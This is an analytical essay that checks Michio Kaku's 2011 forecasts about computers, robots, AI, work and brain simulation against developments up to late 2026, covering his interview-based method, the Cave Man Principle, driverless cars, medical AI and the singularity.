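# Michio Kaku's forecasts of AI and robotics in Physics of the Future (2011)

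## The book and its method: interviews, physical law and human nature

Michio Kaku is an American theoretical physicist at the City College of New York. He co-founded string field theory, a mathematical framework for the idea that particles are tiny vibrating strings. He is best known as a television and radio presenter and writer of bestselling books on science and its future.

Doubleday published Kaku's *Physics of the Future* on 15 March 2011. In it he forecasts how science will change daily life up to 2100. Three of its eight main chapters, on the computer, AI and wealth, contain most of his discussion of computing, robots and work. The others cover medicine, nanotechnology, energy, space travel and the future of humanity, and the book closes with a scenario of an ordinary day in 2100. Kaku sorts his forecasts into three periods: the near future (to 2030), midcentury (2030 to 2070) and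 the far future (2070 to 2100). Readers sometimes confuse the book with *Visions*, his 1997 book of forecasts, which has a similar plan but different dates. *Visions* is the one the blogger Dan Luu scored in 2022.

Much of the timing in the computer chapter comes from Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Kaku treats it as a doubling of computer power about every 18 months. Over ten years, doubling every 18 months multiplies power by about 100, compared with 32 for doubling every two years. In *Is this sci fi*, an April 2011 interview with The Christian Science Monitor, he expected the trend to continue for "the next 10 years or so" before it would sputter and collapse.

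### Three hundred scientists

Kaku trusts the forecasts mainly because they come from the people doing the research. He interviewed more than 300 scientists and, as he told The Christian Science Monitor, asked them "very concrete questions", such as who will have jobs and how people will communicate by computer.

Interviews like these are good evidence about the state of research in 2011. Someone who builds robots knows what works in the laboratory and which obstacle comes next, but has no special knowledge of what households will pay for in 2030, and probably chose the field partly out of faith in its prospects. Kaku also asked specialists about their own specialties instead of putting the same question to all 300 people, so any single forecast may rest on the views of only a few.

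When Kaku explained his method in 2011, he gave no rule for choosing the scientists he interviewed and attached no probabilities to his predicted dates. He seems to have met some of the scientists through broadcasting. The physicist Athene Donald, reviewing *Physics of the Future* (2011) for Times Higher Education, cited a passage in which Kaku meets a biologist at a radio studio, and guessed that he had tried many of the book's gadgets while preparing television programmes. Scientists who appear on air may well be more confident about the future than their colleagues. Donald also objected to Kaku's statement that avatars, robot bodies that a person would control from a distance, "may be possible in the future", calling it "unrebuttable and valueless". It is hard to disagree with her, because Kaku gave no probability.

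Neil Gershenfeld, a physicist at MIT, reviewed *Physics of the Future* (2011) for Physics Today and called it "a kind of future by committee". He traced particular gaps to the choice of interviewees. Kaku describes printed organic LEDs as the technology for electronic paper but leaves out the electronic ink that e-readers already used. He explains quantum computing through superposition but omits entanglement, which is essential to it. Some forecasts had already come true. Kaku promises real-time translation of speech, and Gershenfeld replied that "there's an app for that". Such errors are to be expected in a book based on interviews that were not checked against a survey of each field.

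Kaku also holds that insiders forecast science better than outside commentators. His favourite precedent is the French novelist Jules Verne. In a March 2011 talk at the Commonwealth Club, he said Verne's moon novel got the launch site and journey time right, came within 10 percent of the capsule's true size, and was wrong only about the propulsion. Verne is an odd example because he was himself an outsider. At most, his case shows that an outsider who studies the science can forecast well, and it is one success picked from many forgotten forecasts.

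The historian Patrick McCray's 2013 post *A Boring Future* discussed a newspaper article in which Kaku repeated much of the book. McCray quoted Arthur C. Clarke's rule that a distinguished elderly scientist who says something is possible is almost certainly right. The rule covers only what is possible, whereas Kaku also needs his insiders to predict when it will happen. McCray also passed on the joking advice of the science fiction writer Tim Maughan, who would rather ask a banker than a physicist about the future. Bankers do have to consider who will pay.

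### Prototypes and physical law

When interviewers compared the book to science fiction, Kaku answered that "everything in my book has a prototype". This requirement excludes a lot of fantasy, but a working prototype shows only that somebody can make a thing at least once. It doesn't show what the thing would cost to produce in volume, whether it would work reliably outside the laboratory, or whether anyone would want it.

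The prototype can also be a different object from the product. One of Kaku's examples is a contact lens that puts the internet in front of the wearer's eye. As evidence, he told The Christian Science Monitor that he had tried a military version, but that device was an eyepiece. A lens that sits on the eye is much harder to make because, as Gershenfeld pointed out, the eye cannot focus on a light source that close unless the display controls the phase or angle of the light. Kaku does not discuss this. Gershenfeld called such cases "aspirational technologies" and thought Kaku had reported them from their promoters' descriptions without examining the physics. Kaku also gave different dates for the lenses. He told the Monitor that they would arrive by 2020, but in an interview about the book with Democracy Now! he said "perhaps within 10 to 15 years".

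Kaku's other safeguard is that every forecast should be consistent with the basic laws of physics, which will probably not change before 2100. Gershenfeld found the premise appealing, and it does rule out some things permanently, such as machines that run without energy. But it leaves an enormous range of possibilities, and being physically possible doesn't mean a technology will exist by a given date. Household robots, for example, were already consistent with physical law in 1960, but no law requires them to exist by 2060.

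Physical law helps to date a forecast only when combined with a measured trend, which Kaku does rather well in one case. In *Michio Kaku looks to the physics of the future*, an interview by Aaron Leonard (2011) for Physics World, he explained why Moore's law must end for silicon. Packing more operations into a smaller space builds up heat. Once a transistor is only a few atoms across, quantum uncertainty also prevents designers from being sure where the electrons are, so the circuit leaks. Because the rate of shrinking was known, he could put a rough date on the limit. Most forecasts about robots and jobs lack such a trend.

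Kaku also did not always apply the safeguard. In the closing scenario, a magnetically levitating car rarely needs fuel because there is "almost no friction to slow it down". Gershenfeld noted that this would be true only if the atmosphere were frictionless as well. At high speed, a vehicle's engine does much of its work against air resistance.

Funding is another gap in the book. *The Human Future* (2011), a review in Issues in Science and Technology, recommended the book highly but criticized Kaku for playing down how much public investment his advances would need. Donald complained more broadly that Kaku had shown what could happen but said little about what people would find practically, socially or financially acceptable. Physics World's *Predicting the impact of science* (1998) had raised a similar objection to *Visions*. Kaku was aware of the funding problem, at least for large scientific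 projects. He reminded Leonard that the United States had cancelled its giant particle accelerator, the Superconducting Super Collider, in 1993, and warned that "the public may simply pull the plug". He concluded that physicists should explain themselves better, but he could also have concluded that forecasts that depend on public money deserve less confidence.

### The Cave Man Principle

Kaku uses what he calls the Cave Man Principle to judge which technologies people will accept. It holds that when a technology conflicts with desires inherited from early humans, people follow those desires. He argues that human personality has probably changed little in 100,000 years, so people still want physical contact, the good opinion of their peers and evidence they can hold in their hands.

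His standard example is the paperless office. Offices kept printing even though computers were expected to replace paper. In a talk reported by Associations Now (2013), Kaku attributed this to the hunter's wish for "proof of the kill". Just as a carcass is better than a story about one, a printed page feels more solid than a file. Cybertourism, the idea that people would visit distant places on a screen instead of travelling, failed for a related reason. *The Caveman in Your Cube*, Knopf Doubleday's page for one of Kaku's later books, compares a ticket to the Taj Mahal with a beautiful picture of it, and a concert seat with a CD of the same musician. According to the page, people choose "high-touch" over "high-tech" "every time".

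Most people would probably choose the concert if offered either one free, but a forecaster also needs to know how much people will use each. People spend far more hours listening to recordings than at concerts, because recordings are cheap and available at any hour. A company that followed the principle when deciding in 1980 whether to build a CD factory would have made a serious mistake.

### Working from home as a test

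At the same 2013 talk, Kaku applied the principle to telework. Forecasters had expected people to leave the cities once they could work from anywhere, but people had stayed. He attributed this to human nature, an explanation the pandemic has since tested.

Barrero, Bloom and Davis (2023), in *The Evolution of Work from Home*, report that Americans worked under half a percent of their paid days at home in 1965 and 7 percent in 2019. During the lockdowns in May 2020, the economists' monthly survey put the share at 61.5 percent, according to the think tank AEI. The share was 28 percent in June 2023 and has fallen only slightly since. Barrero, Bloom and colleagues (2026), in *SWAA September 2026 Updates*, report about 26 percent for July 2026. Over the preceding year, 62 percent of full-time employees worked entirely on site, 26 percent split the week and 12 percent were fully remote.

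The exact size of the jump is disputed. AEI objects to charts that join this survey to an older one with a different question. In *Measuring Work from Home*, Buckman, Barrero and colleagues (2025) compared the main sources and found headline rates from about 15 percent to 35 percent or more. Once they aligned the definitions and populations, the range for 2024 narrowed to between 18 and 28 percent. Even the bottom of that range is more than double the 2019 figure.

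Some of the dispersal Kaku had ruled out also began. Barrero and colleagues note that house prices rose 40 percent in the outermost suburbs and 9 percent in city centres between February 2020 and November 2022. In July 2022, foot traffic in the business districts of the largest cities was still only 60 percent of its old level.

As the pandemic eased, Kaku said in VISION by Protiviti's *Michio Kaku on cities, AI, brain net, fusion power, digital immortality* that "the pendulum went too far" and that jobs would become hybrid. He argued that bosses have to judge character and leadership in person because body language does not come across on Zoom. Office attendance patterns give his argument some support. Hybrid employees tend to come in from Tuesday to Thursday and use those days for meetings, training and mentoring. Workers in their early twenties, who have the most to gain from being around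 colleagues, work from home the least.

But the strong form of the principle, in which high-touch wins every time, fits the evidence poorly. If a preference for meeting in person decided where people work, workers would ask for more office days than their employers require, but they ask for fewer. Buckman and colleagues found that people in every major demographic group want more days at home than they get, and cite survey evidence that Americans value the option of two or three home days a week at about 8 percent of pay. Much of the on-site majority also reflects the nature of the work, since a cook has to be in the kitchen regardless of any inherited preference.

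A defender of Kaku could answer that home is high-touch too, because parents want to be near their children. The home-working rate is seven percentage points higher among workers with a child under eight. That answer may be correct, but then the same principle explains both staying at home and going to the office, and it would have fitted a final home-working share of 5 percent or 50 percent about equally well. It does correctly predict that screens would not replace the office altogether, but this does little to narrow the range of possible outcomes.

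Barrero, Bloom and Davis (2021), by contrast, made a numerical forecast, so its error can be measured. In *Why Working From Home Will Stick*, published in January 2021, they used surveys of 22,500 Americans to predict that about 22 percent of full workdays would be worked from home after the pandemic. That was 6 points too low for mid-2023 and 4 points too low for July 2026. They had the large advantage of writing ten months into the pandemic, which nobody could fairly expect Kaku to have foreseen in 2011. They also had a mechanism that the Cave Man Principle lacks: people tried working from home, found that they got more done than they had expected, and changed their minds. Kaku treats desires as fixed, so his principle has little room for people discovering what they like.

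### Inventions with no prototype

The Economist's March 2011 review, "Suspension of disbelief", was sceptical of long-range prediction in general, because many of the technologies that disrupted the previous century came from "unknown unknowns", developments that no forecaster had anticipated. A June 2011 post on the London Review of Books blog said that forecasters had expected holographic films and virtual reality helmets, but nobody had foreseen text messaging or Twitter. The writer thought Kaku was repeating the mistake by assuming that the future would arrive in high definition.

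This objection is more fundamental than the complaints about missing topics, because better interviewing would not answer it. Kaku includes only technologies that already have a prototype, so he leaves out anything nobody has started to build. This rule makes each forecast more credible but the overall picture less complete. Text messaging is also hard to reconcile with the Cave Man Principle, since it is one of the least high-touch ways to talk to a friend.

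Kaku conceded to The Christian Science Monitor that "predictions will always be flawed" and claimed only that his was the most authoritative attempt. When the interviewer asked whether being permanently connected might be unsettling, he answered that there would always be an off switch.

### Literal and directional readings

Whether Kaku's forecasts came true depends partly on how strictly they are read. On a literal reading, a forecast is correct only if everything it states happened by its date, which is harsh on someone who was right about a technology but two years off on the date. A directional reading gives credit if events moved the way the forecaster said, even if they came late or only in part. This can be far too generous, because a writer who predicts more of every technology will nearly always have the direction right.

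Suppose a forecaster wrote in 2011 that most homes would have a laundry-folding machine by 2020, but the first one went on sale in 2023 and one home in twenty now has one. The forecast failed as written, but it earns some credit if judged on the direction of change.

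## Computers, robots and jobs: the forecasts to 2030 against events up to late 2026

Kaku's forecasts for the near future run to 2030, so most verdicts on them in late 2026 are provisional. A few forecasts can already be judged because Kaku gave interviewers dates well before 2030.

For the near future, the book forecasts internet glasses and contact lenses, driverless cars, wall screens, and software that gives medical and legal advice. Kaku was vaguer about when there would be chips in everything. In the authorised extract published in Salon as *What happens when computers stop shrinking?* (2011), he wrote only that almost everything around us will "eventually" become intelligent. He expected silicon's progress to end around 2020.

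| Forecast | State of affairs in late 2026 | Literal reading | Directional reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet in glasses | On sale, some with a small screen and live translation | Correct for the device, not yet for everyday use | Correct |
| Internet in contact lenses | Prototypes, apparently no product | Missed his 2020 date, open until 2030 | Slight credit |
| Driverless cars | Over half a million Waymo rides a week, none on freeways | Missed his dates of 2019 and 2020, open until 2030 | Correct |
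| Wall screens like wallpaper, as cheap as still pictures | Large thin televisions are common, screen-covered walls are rare | Not met, unlikely by 2030 | Partly correct |
| Chips in nearly every object, replacing the bar code | Billions of connected devices, but shops still scan printed codes | Not met | Correct |
| Medical advice from software | Widely available, with a few legal powers to prescribe | Mostly correct | Correct |
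| Legal advice from software | Widely available, sometimes with invented cases | Mostly correct | Correct |
| End of silicon's progress around 2020, Silicon Valley a possible rust belt | Slower progress, a richer Silicon Valley | Wrong | Right about the slowdown, wrong about the decline |

### Glasses, walls and chips

At the Commonwealth Club in March 2011, Kaku said that the internet "of the next 10 years will be in your glasses". Google tried this in 2013 with Glass, a headset it stopped selling to consumers in 2015. In September 2025, Meta began selling glasses with a small screen in one lens for $799. They show messages and can caption or translate another person's speech, which is much of what Kaku described. He also expected the display to identify strangers and show their biographies. Two Harvard students demonstrated this in 2024 by connecting Meta's camera glasses to a face-search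 engine, but declined to release the software because of privacy concerns.

The contact lens forecast has fared less well. Kaku's dates for it were inconsistent in the two interviews discussed earlier, and there were others. In AARP's *Interview With Michio Kaku, Author of 'Physics of the Future'*, he said a lens that translates speech was about a decade away. EE Journal quoted an NPR report that gave "30 years or less". The dates range from 2020 to 2041, so the forecast is hard to prove wrong. Mojo Vision, a California company, built a working prototype that its chief executive wore in 2022, so the optical problem that Gershenfeld raised had at least a partial solution. The company stopped development in January 2023 because it could not raise the money.

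Kaku wrote in the Salon extract that wall monitors would come to resemble wallpaper or family photographs, and that moving pictures would cost as little as static ones. Screens have become much larger and cheaper, but they still cost more than a poster, which sells for a few dollars and needs no power.

He also expected chips to become cheaper than a plastic wrapper and to replace the bar code. Clothing shops use radio tags that cost a few cents each. But GS1, the organisation that runs the bar code system, is preparing shops to switch by the end of 2027 to a square printed code, which costs nothing beyond the ink. The research firm IoT Analytics put the number of connected devices at about 21 billion for the end of 2025. That is two to three per person, whereas Kaku imagined thousands of chips inside every artifact.

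### Driverless cars

Google revealed its self-driving project in October 2010, five months before the book came out. Kaku told AARP and Democracy Now! that Google aimed to perfect the car within eight years, or by about 2019. An NPR piece carried by Public Radio Tulsa (2011) said the cars would probably be ready in the next decade and would end the need for high school driving lessons. In The New Daily's *Talking walls and robot doctors the way of the future* (2014), Kaku made a bolder forecast that self-driving cars would be on sale within three years and commonplace by 2020.

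Waymo, the company that grew out of Google's driverless car project, opened a driverless taxi service to the general public in part of the Phoenix area in October 2020. The forecast that driverless cars would be "ready in the next decade" was about right for that area, but the forecast that they would be "commonplace by 2020" was wrong.

Waymo's service has since grown to more than half a million rides a week (Sataua, 2026, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*). This is still tiny compared with ordinary driving. If each of the roughly 240 million licensed drivers in the United States made only two trips a day, Waymo's share would be about one trip in 6,700.

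The safety record is the strongest part of the case for Kaku. Waymo analysed more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026 and, as Sataua reports, found 82 percent fewer injury crashes than for comparable human drivers. The company did the analysis itself and chooses where its cars drive, but the gap is too large to dismiss on those grounds. The mileage is too small for a firm comparison of deaths. American roads have roughly one death per 80 million miles, so human drivers would have had only about three over the same distance.

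Kaku told AARP in 2011 that the driverless car was "already safer than a human driver". The evidence at the time could not have supported that claim. Google had announced only 140,000 miles of testing, with a person ready to take over, while American drivers average around half a million miles between crashes that the police record. Kaku did turn out to be right about where the technology was going.

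On 11 November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. Kelety (2026), in *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*, reports that three of the cars entered a construction zone on 5 November. The next day, another tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic in San Francisco. The department called the freeway service "an imminent hazard to public safety", citing repeated incursions and similar incidents in May. The ban lasts until Waymo shows that it has fixed the problem.

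Waymo then suspended all freeway rides for the second time in 2026, but rides on city streets continued. It had offered freeway rides in five of its 13 operating areas, according to Aguilar Prieto (2026), in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*. Waymo says the construction zone incidents involved no injuries or collisions.

The ban is compatible with the injury figures. A crash rate averages over every mile, including millions of easy ones, while a regulator has to worry about a rare mistake that could kill a road crew. The ban matters for Kaku's forecast because he described a car that takes its owner anywhere. Waymo sells rides within areas it has chosen, and those areas have just become smaller. The forecast could still come literally true by 2030, but service would have to expand much faster than it has over the past six years.

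### Doctors and lawyers in software

Kaku told AARP that an animated doctor on the bathroom wall could help with 99 percent of aches and pains. It would always be on call and "dirt cheap because it's a software program". People would still need a hospital for surgery and cancer treatment.

Microsoft AI (2026) tested something close to this in *Building Medical Superintelligence*. Its system MAI-DxO and a group of generalist physicians worked through simulated cases, asking questions and ordering tests before making a diagnosis. On very hard cases from the New England Journal of Medicine, the system was right 83 percent of the time, compared with 36 percent for physicians with reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80 percent and the physicians 47 percent.

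The emergency result bears more directly on Kaku's forecast, since few people with a sore back have the kind of disease that journals report. Both tests used simulated cases, though, and a real patient may leave out the important symptom or need a physical examination. Still, advice on everyday complaints is an easier task than either test, and anyone with a phone can now get it for little or nothing. Kaku was right about this well before 2030, although the advice doesn't come through a bathroom wall and nobody has measured the 99 percent figure.

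AI is gaining permission to treat patients much more slowly than it is gaining the ability to advise them. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review, 2026) describes a pilot, begun on 5 October 2026, that lets an AI from Nolla Health prescribe for acne without a doctor's visit. The AI can choose only from a short list of creams and other topical treatments. A physician approves each prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions afterwards for the next 400, and then checks a weekly sample. Utah had already let another company's AI renew nearly 200 common medications. Kaku's method doesn't estimate how long regulators will take, and they may account for most of the delay in medicine.

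Legal advice has followed a similar course, though it has been tested less. Chatbots explain leases and draft letters for people who would never have paid a lawyer. They can also give wrong answers that sound certain. In 2023 a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 over a brief that cited cases ChatGPT had made up. Kaku seems to separate advice from advocacy. *Prof Michio Kaku Walks Audience Into a Profound Future During RSNA Session* quotes him as saying at a later radiology conference that robots "can't argue a legal case".

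### The end of silicon's progress

In the Salon extract, Kaku wrote that Moore's law would gradually stop holding "around 2020 or soon afterward", and that Silicon Valley might slowly become a rust belt unless someone found a replacement technology. Some summaries wrongly date this to midcentury, perhaps because a few paragraphs earlier he considers what would happen if the law lasted another fifty years and says that "by midcentury, a new dynamic will occur". A May 2011 column in Northside SF confirms the earlier date, quoting him as saying that "by 2020, Moore's Law will flatten out".

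Kaku's reasoning starts from how factories make chips. They shine ultraviolet light through a stencil onto silicon, and the wavelength limits how fine the pattern can be. He put the shortest usable wavelength at 10 nanometres, which allows transistors about thirty atoms across. He expected the thinnest layers to be about five atoms thick before long, thin enough for the leakage he described to Leonard.

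The second half of Kaku's argument is economic. He argued that people replace their computers because new ones are faster, and would stop buying them if each generation were no better than the last. Since chips are in so many products, entire industries would come to a halt and millions of people could lose their jobs.

The physics has held up fairly well. Shrinking transistors did become harder, and engineers kept going partly by redesigning the transistor so that its gate, the part that switches the current on and off, wraps around the channel and reduces leakage. How much progress slowed depends on whether one counts transistors per chip or per piece of silicon. Nvidia's A100 chip of 2020 has 54 billion transistors and its B200 of 2024 has 208 billion, nearly four times as many, which matches a doubling every two years. Kaku's 18-month doubling would have required more than a sixfold increase.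 But the B200 joins two pieces of silicon with 104 billion transistors each, so the number on a single piece took about four years to double.

The economic half of Kaku's forecast failed. In October 2025, Nvidia, a Silicon Valley company, became the first company worth $5 trillion. Kaku had assumed that demand for chips depends on each generation being much faster than the last. But AI developers could also get more computing power by running tens of thousands of chips together, so slower progress per chip gave them a reason to buy more.

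In November 2021, Kaku repeated his warning that Silicon Valley risked becoming a rust belt, but this time he gave no date and named quantum computers as the cause (*Michio Kaku*, LSE Business Review). He had hedged the original warning with "may" and "unless", which makes it about as hard to rebut as the avatar forecast that Donald criticised.

### Pattern recognition and common sense

Kaku was much more cautious about robots than about computers. He thought robots were limited because they lacked pattern recognition and common sense. A robot's camera may be sharper than a human eye, but the robot receives a grid of coloured dots and has to work out that some of them form a chair, which looks different from every angle and in every light. Common sense covers the everyday facts that no one needs to teach an adult, such as that water is wet, that mothers are older than their daughters, and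 that a string can pull but not push.

Kaku expected common sense to be hard for computers because he thought programmers would have to write millions of rules for it. There was good evidence for this at the time. The best-known attempt was Cyc, a project led by the computer scientist Doug Lenat to enter everyday knowledge by hand in a formal language. Stanford Magazine reported that after 18 years Cyc held about 1.5 million assertions, such as "Water is wet". Its builders also had to sort the facts into separate compartments so that "Vampires don't exist" would not contradict "Dracula is a vampire". If common sense took 100 million rules, Cyc would have needed roughly another 1,200 years at its average rate of about 230 assertions a day.

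Kaku did not foresee that programmers could skip writing the rules. A neural network starts with millions or billions of adjustable numbers set more or less at random. It predicts something about an example, such as what a photograph shows or which word comes next in a sentence, and a procedure then adjusts all the numbers slightly to reduce the error. After enough examples, the network predicts well. To predict the word after "you can pull with a string but you can't", it needs something that works like knowledge of strings. Text from the internet supplies the examples for this kind of prediction.

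This approach was decades old in 2011 but had not yet convincingly beaten the alternatives. It first did so for images in autumn 2012, some 18 months after the book came out, when a network built by Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton cut the error rate in the main image recognition contest from about 26 percent to 15 percent. Kaku had described the obstacles accurately but was wrong about what it would take to overcome them.

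By late 2026, the best AI models have mostly solved written tests of common sense. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly et al., 2026) contains 544 questions that people find easy, built from questions that at least one model had already got wrong. The best five of 18 models answered 96 to 98 percent correctly on one try. When models had to answer correctly across repeated tries and close variants of a question, the average for those five fell to 86 percent. That is tolerable in a chatbot but a more serious problem in a household robot, which makes thousands of small judgments a day.

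Errors in visual perception accounted for 73 percent of the wrong answers, and giving the models more time to reason helped far less with pictures than with text. Pattern recognition has therefore lasted longer than the other obstacle Kaku named. Kaku told Democracy Now! that construction workers would keep their jobs because "every construction site is different". Fifteen years later, Waymo's cars had trouble in construction zones.

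Kaku has been slow to revise his view. At the radiology conference he still named both weaknesses and added a third, dealing with people. In 2023 he told CNN that chatbots were "glorified tape recorders" that splice together snippets of human writing, according to Slashdot's *Top Physicist Says Chatbots Are Just 'Glorified Tape Recorders'*. He also said they could not tell true from false. His criticism was reasonable for the chatbots of 2023, which often made things up, but it fits poorly with systems that now prove theorems nobody had proved before.

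### Who keeps a job

Kaku's forecast for work follows from the same two obstacles. If robots can only repeat a fixed motion, they will replace people whose jobs consist of repetitive motions. He told Democracy Now! that car and textile workers would lose out, while gardeners, builders and police officers would keep their jobs because every plant, site and crime is different. Among middle-class workers, he expected middlemen such as tellers, brokers and low-level agents to lose out because customers could go online and deal directly. Stockbrokers could survive only by selling advice. Three years later, he told The New Daily that blue-collar jobs would last through the near future because robots were still primitive, which implies that the protection is temporary.

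Kaku places the winners in what he calls intellectual capitalism, an economy in which wealth comes more from creativity and knowledge than from physical goods. He liked to repeat Tony Blair's line that England earned more from rock music than from coal. He listed books, films, science, leadership and software among the things that machines cannot do.

Some of this has happened as Kaku predicted. Gardeners and builders still have work, and the number of bank tellers in the United States fell from more than half a million in 2010 to roughly 350,000 in 2023. But estate agents are middlemen too, and membership of the National Association of Realtors grew from about 1 million to about 1.5 million between 2011 and 2024. American car and parts makers employed around 700,000 people in 2011 and around a million in 2024. The comparison exaggerates the industry's growth because it was recovering from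 a deep slump in 2011, but employment rose even as the industry kept buying robots.

The effect of recent AI on jobs is less clear, and studies from 2026 disagree. Stanford researchers Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...*, found that employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI was 19 percent below that of their peers. Banque de France (2026), in *Generative AI*, reported that permanent hiring of young people in France had fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, with no discernible fall in total headcount. Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially cut hiring, according to Head Topics (2026), in *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline*. Youth hiring in Canada also fell in jobs that AI barely touches, which suggests another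 cause, perhaps a weak economy.

These findings conflict less than they seem to, because a company that needs fewer junior staff will usually stop hiring before it dismisses anyone. Young applicants would therefore be affected first, while total employment hardly changed. The Canadian result is a good reason to doubt that AI caused the whole drop. Even the most pessimistic of the three findings does not yet show anything like the collapse Kaku predicted for repetitive work.

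Kaku's forecast fits events worst on which kinds of work are under pressure. He listed software and science among the things that machines cannot do. The jobs most exposed to AI are largely office jobs, including programming, and AI now writes most of the code at the leading AI companies. In *The Mathocalypse*, Scott Aaronson (2026) described OpenAI's proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a famous open problem about how closely computers can approximate the answers to hard questions. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof introduces a completely new construction.

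Kaku had the order wrong because he assumed that work that is hard for people must be hard for machines. Learning systems need examples, and the internet has a great deal of code, essays and proofs but very few records of how a gardener's hands move while pruning a rose. Computers can also check code and proofs, so a system can practise on its own and find out when it has succeeded.

Kaku could still be right that knowledge will bring in more of the world's wealth than commodities do, but his argument that people will earn that wealth is weaker. He told Democracy Now! that food gets cheaper every year because companies can mass-produce it, whereas "the mind cannot be mass-produced". A company that has trained one capable model can run thousands of copies, so by his reasoning the price of much intellectual work should now fall as food prices have.

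## Emotional robots, brain simulation and the singularity: the forecasts for 2030 to 2100

Kaku expects robots to remain primitive until about 2030. In the AI chapter of *Physics of the Future*, he predicts that they will gain more capable bodies and then emotions by midcentury (2030 to 2070). He also asks whether machines will become conscious and overtake people in the far future (2070 to 2100). It is too early to judge these forecasts, but fifteen years of research bear on his reasons for them.

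Kaku expects midcentury robots to include modular ones, made of small identical units that can link up as a snake to crawl through rubble and then rearrange themselves into legs. He also expects robots to perform routine surgery on their own, whereas in 2011 surgeons steered mechanical arms from a console. In 2025, a Johns Hopkins team's robot clipped and cut the ducts and arteries of eight pig gallbladders without anyone steering it. The organs came from dead pigs, so the robot did not have to cope with bleeding or breathing.

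### Robots with emotions

Kaku thinks midcentury robots will need emotions to make decisions. Choosing means ranking options by how much they matter, and people rely heavily on emotions to do this. His evidence comes from patients with damage to the emotional areas of the brain, or to the links between those areas and the ones used for reasoning. These patients can still think logically, but they struggle with decisions as small as what to buy, because everything seems to have the same value. One patient of the neurologist Antonio Damasio spent nearly half an hour weighing two possible dates for an appointment.

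Damasio's group also tested the idea with a card game in which players draw from four decks, two of which pay well at first but lose money overall. In 1997 the group reported that healthy players began to sweat slightly before reaching for a losing deck, and that many avoided those decks before they could explain why. Patients with damage to the lower middle part of the frontal lobes did neither. Tiago Maia and James McClelland repeated the game with healthy players in 2004 and questioned them in more detail. Most of those who chose well already knew which decks were better, so the bodily reaction may not have been guiding them.

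Even if Damasio is right about people, a machine might not need emotions to make choices. A chess program scores positions and plays the move that leads to the best one. It has something like very narrow values, but no one thinks it has emotions. Kaku's argument supports the weaker conclusion that a useful robot needs priorities.

Another reason he expects emotional robots is that machines living among people will have to recognise moods and respond to them. A robot only needs to display emotion to do this. Kismet, a robot head that Cynthia Breazeal built at MIT in the late 1990s, could raise its eyebrows and droop its ears in response to a person's tone of voice. Today's chatbots can sound sympathetic, so software already has much of this ability, well before 2030.

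Whether any machine feels anything is a separate question, and its behaviour is poor evidence either way. A model trained on human writing would produce sentences about sadness whether or not it felt sad, because people often write such sentences.

### Two ways to copy a brain

Kaku expected progress towards humanlike machines to depend partly on reverse engineering the brain. The chapter describes two ways to work out how the brain functions, by simulating its neurons or by mapping them.

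In a brain simulation, a computer keeps track of many artificial neurons. Each one adds up the signals from its neighbours and, when the total passes a threshold, sends a signal to others. Kaku's main example is IBM's Blue Gene line of supercomputers. In 2009 an IBM team led by Dharmendra Modha used a Blue Gene machine with 147,456 processors to simulate 1.6 billion neurons and about 9 trillion connections. That is roughly the size of a cat's cortex, though the simulation ran hundreds of times slower than a real cortex.

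Kaku used these machines to show how much less efficient computers are than the brain. He estimated that simulating a whole human brain at full speed would take about a billion watts, the output of a nuclear power station. The brain runs on about 20 watts, so the computer would need about 50 million times as much power.

The comparison measures the power needed to imitate neurons on unsuitable hardware. A pocket calculator can multiply two numbers on a tiny fraction of a watt, while simulating every neuron of a person doing the same sum would take a power station. Intelligence could turn out to need much less power than brain simulation, but the comparison doesn't show whether it will.

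Researchers also disagreed about what counts as a simulation. Henry Markram, who ran a rival project on another Blue Gene machine, called IBM's cat-scale claim a hoax because its neurons were far simpler than real ones. Markram himself said in 2009 that a detailed model of the human brain was possible within ten years. The Human Brain Project, which he initially led and the European Union backed from 2013 to 2023, ended without producing such a model.

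The other route is to map the brain's wiring. Researchers cut a brain into very thin slices, photograph each slice with an electron microscope, and follow every nerve fibre from one image to the next. The resulting map of neurons and their connections is called a connectome. In 1986, biologists published the first connectome of a whole animal, a worm with 302 neurons.

Mapping has made good progress since Kaku's book:

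| Year | What researchers mapped | Size |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Whole brain of an adult female fruit fly | 139,255 neurons, about 50 million connections |
| 2025 | One cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex | About 84,000 neurons, 523 million connections |
| 2025 | Brain and nerve cord of a male fruit fly | About 166,000 neurons |

The mouse project covers a piece of tissue the size of a grain of sand, but unlike the fly maps, it lets researchers compare a cell's activity with its connections. Before slicing the tissue, the team recorded tens of thousands of its neurons while the mouse watched videos. Simulation has also advanced, and in November 2025 a Japanese and American team reported a model of an entire mouse cortex, with about 9 million neurons and 26 billion connections, on the Fugaku supercomputer.

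A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, roughly 600,000 times as many as the fly's. Between the worm map of 1986 and the fly map of 2024, the number of neurons mapped grew about 460-fold, doubling every 4.3 years on average. At that pace, a complete human map would arrive around 2107. This is a crude estimate from two points, and the map could well come sooner because software now does most of the tracing that people once did by hand. Still, the estimate suggests that Kaku was sensible to expect work on the human brain to take most of the century.

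A map of a brain's wiring also doesn't explain how the brain works. Biologists have had the worm's wiring for 40 years and still can't reproduce all its behaviour in a computer, partly because the map leaves out how strong each connection is and which chemicals are acting on it. But in 2024 researchers used a very simple simulation built from the fly's wiring to correctly predict many of the neurons that control feeding.

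### The singularity

The singularity is the hypothetical point at which machines surpass human intelligence and further change becomes very fast. The word comes from physics, where it means a place of infinite gravity, such as the centre of a black hole. In an extract on ForkLog from his 2018 book *The Future of Humanity*, Kaku traces its use for computers to the mathematician John von Neumann. The inventor Ray Kurzweil dates the singularity to 2045. By then, in Kaku's summary of Kurzweil's view, a thousand-dollar computer would be a billion times smarter than all humans combined, and each generation of robots would design a better one.

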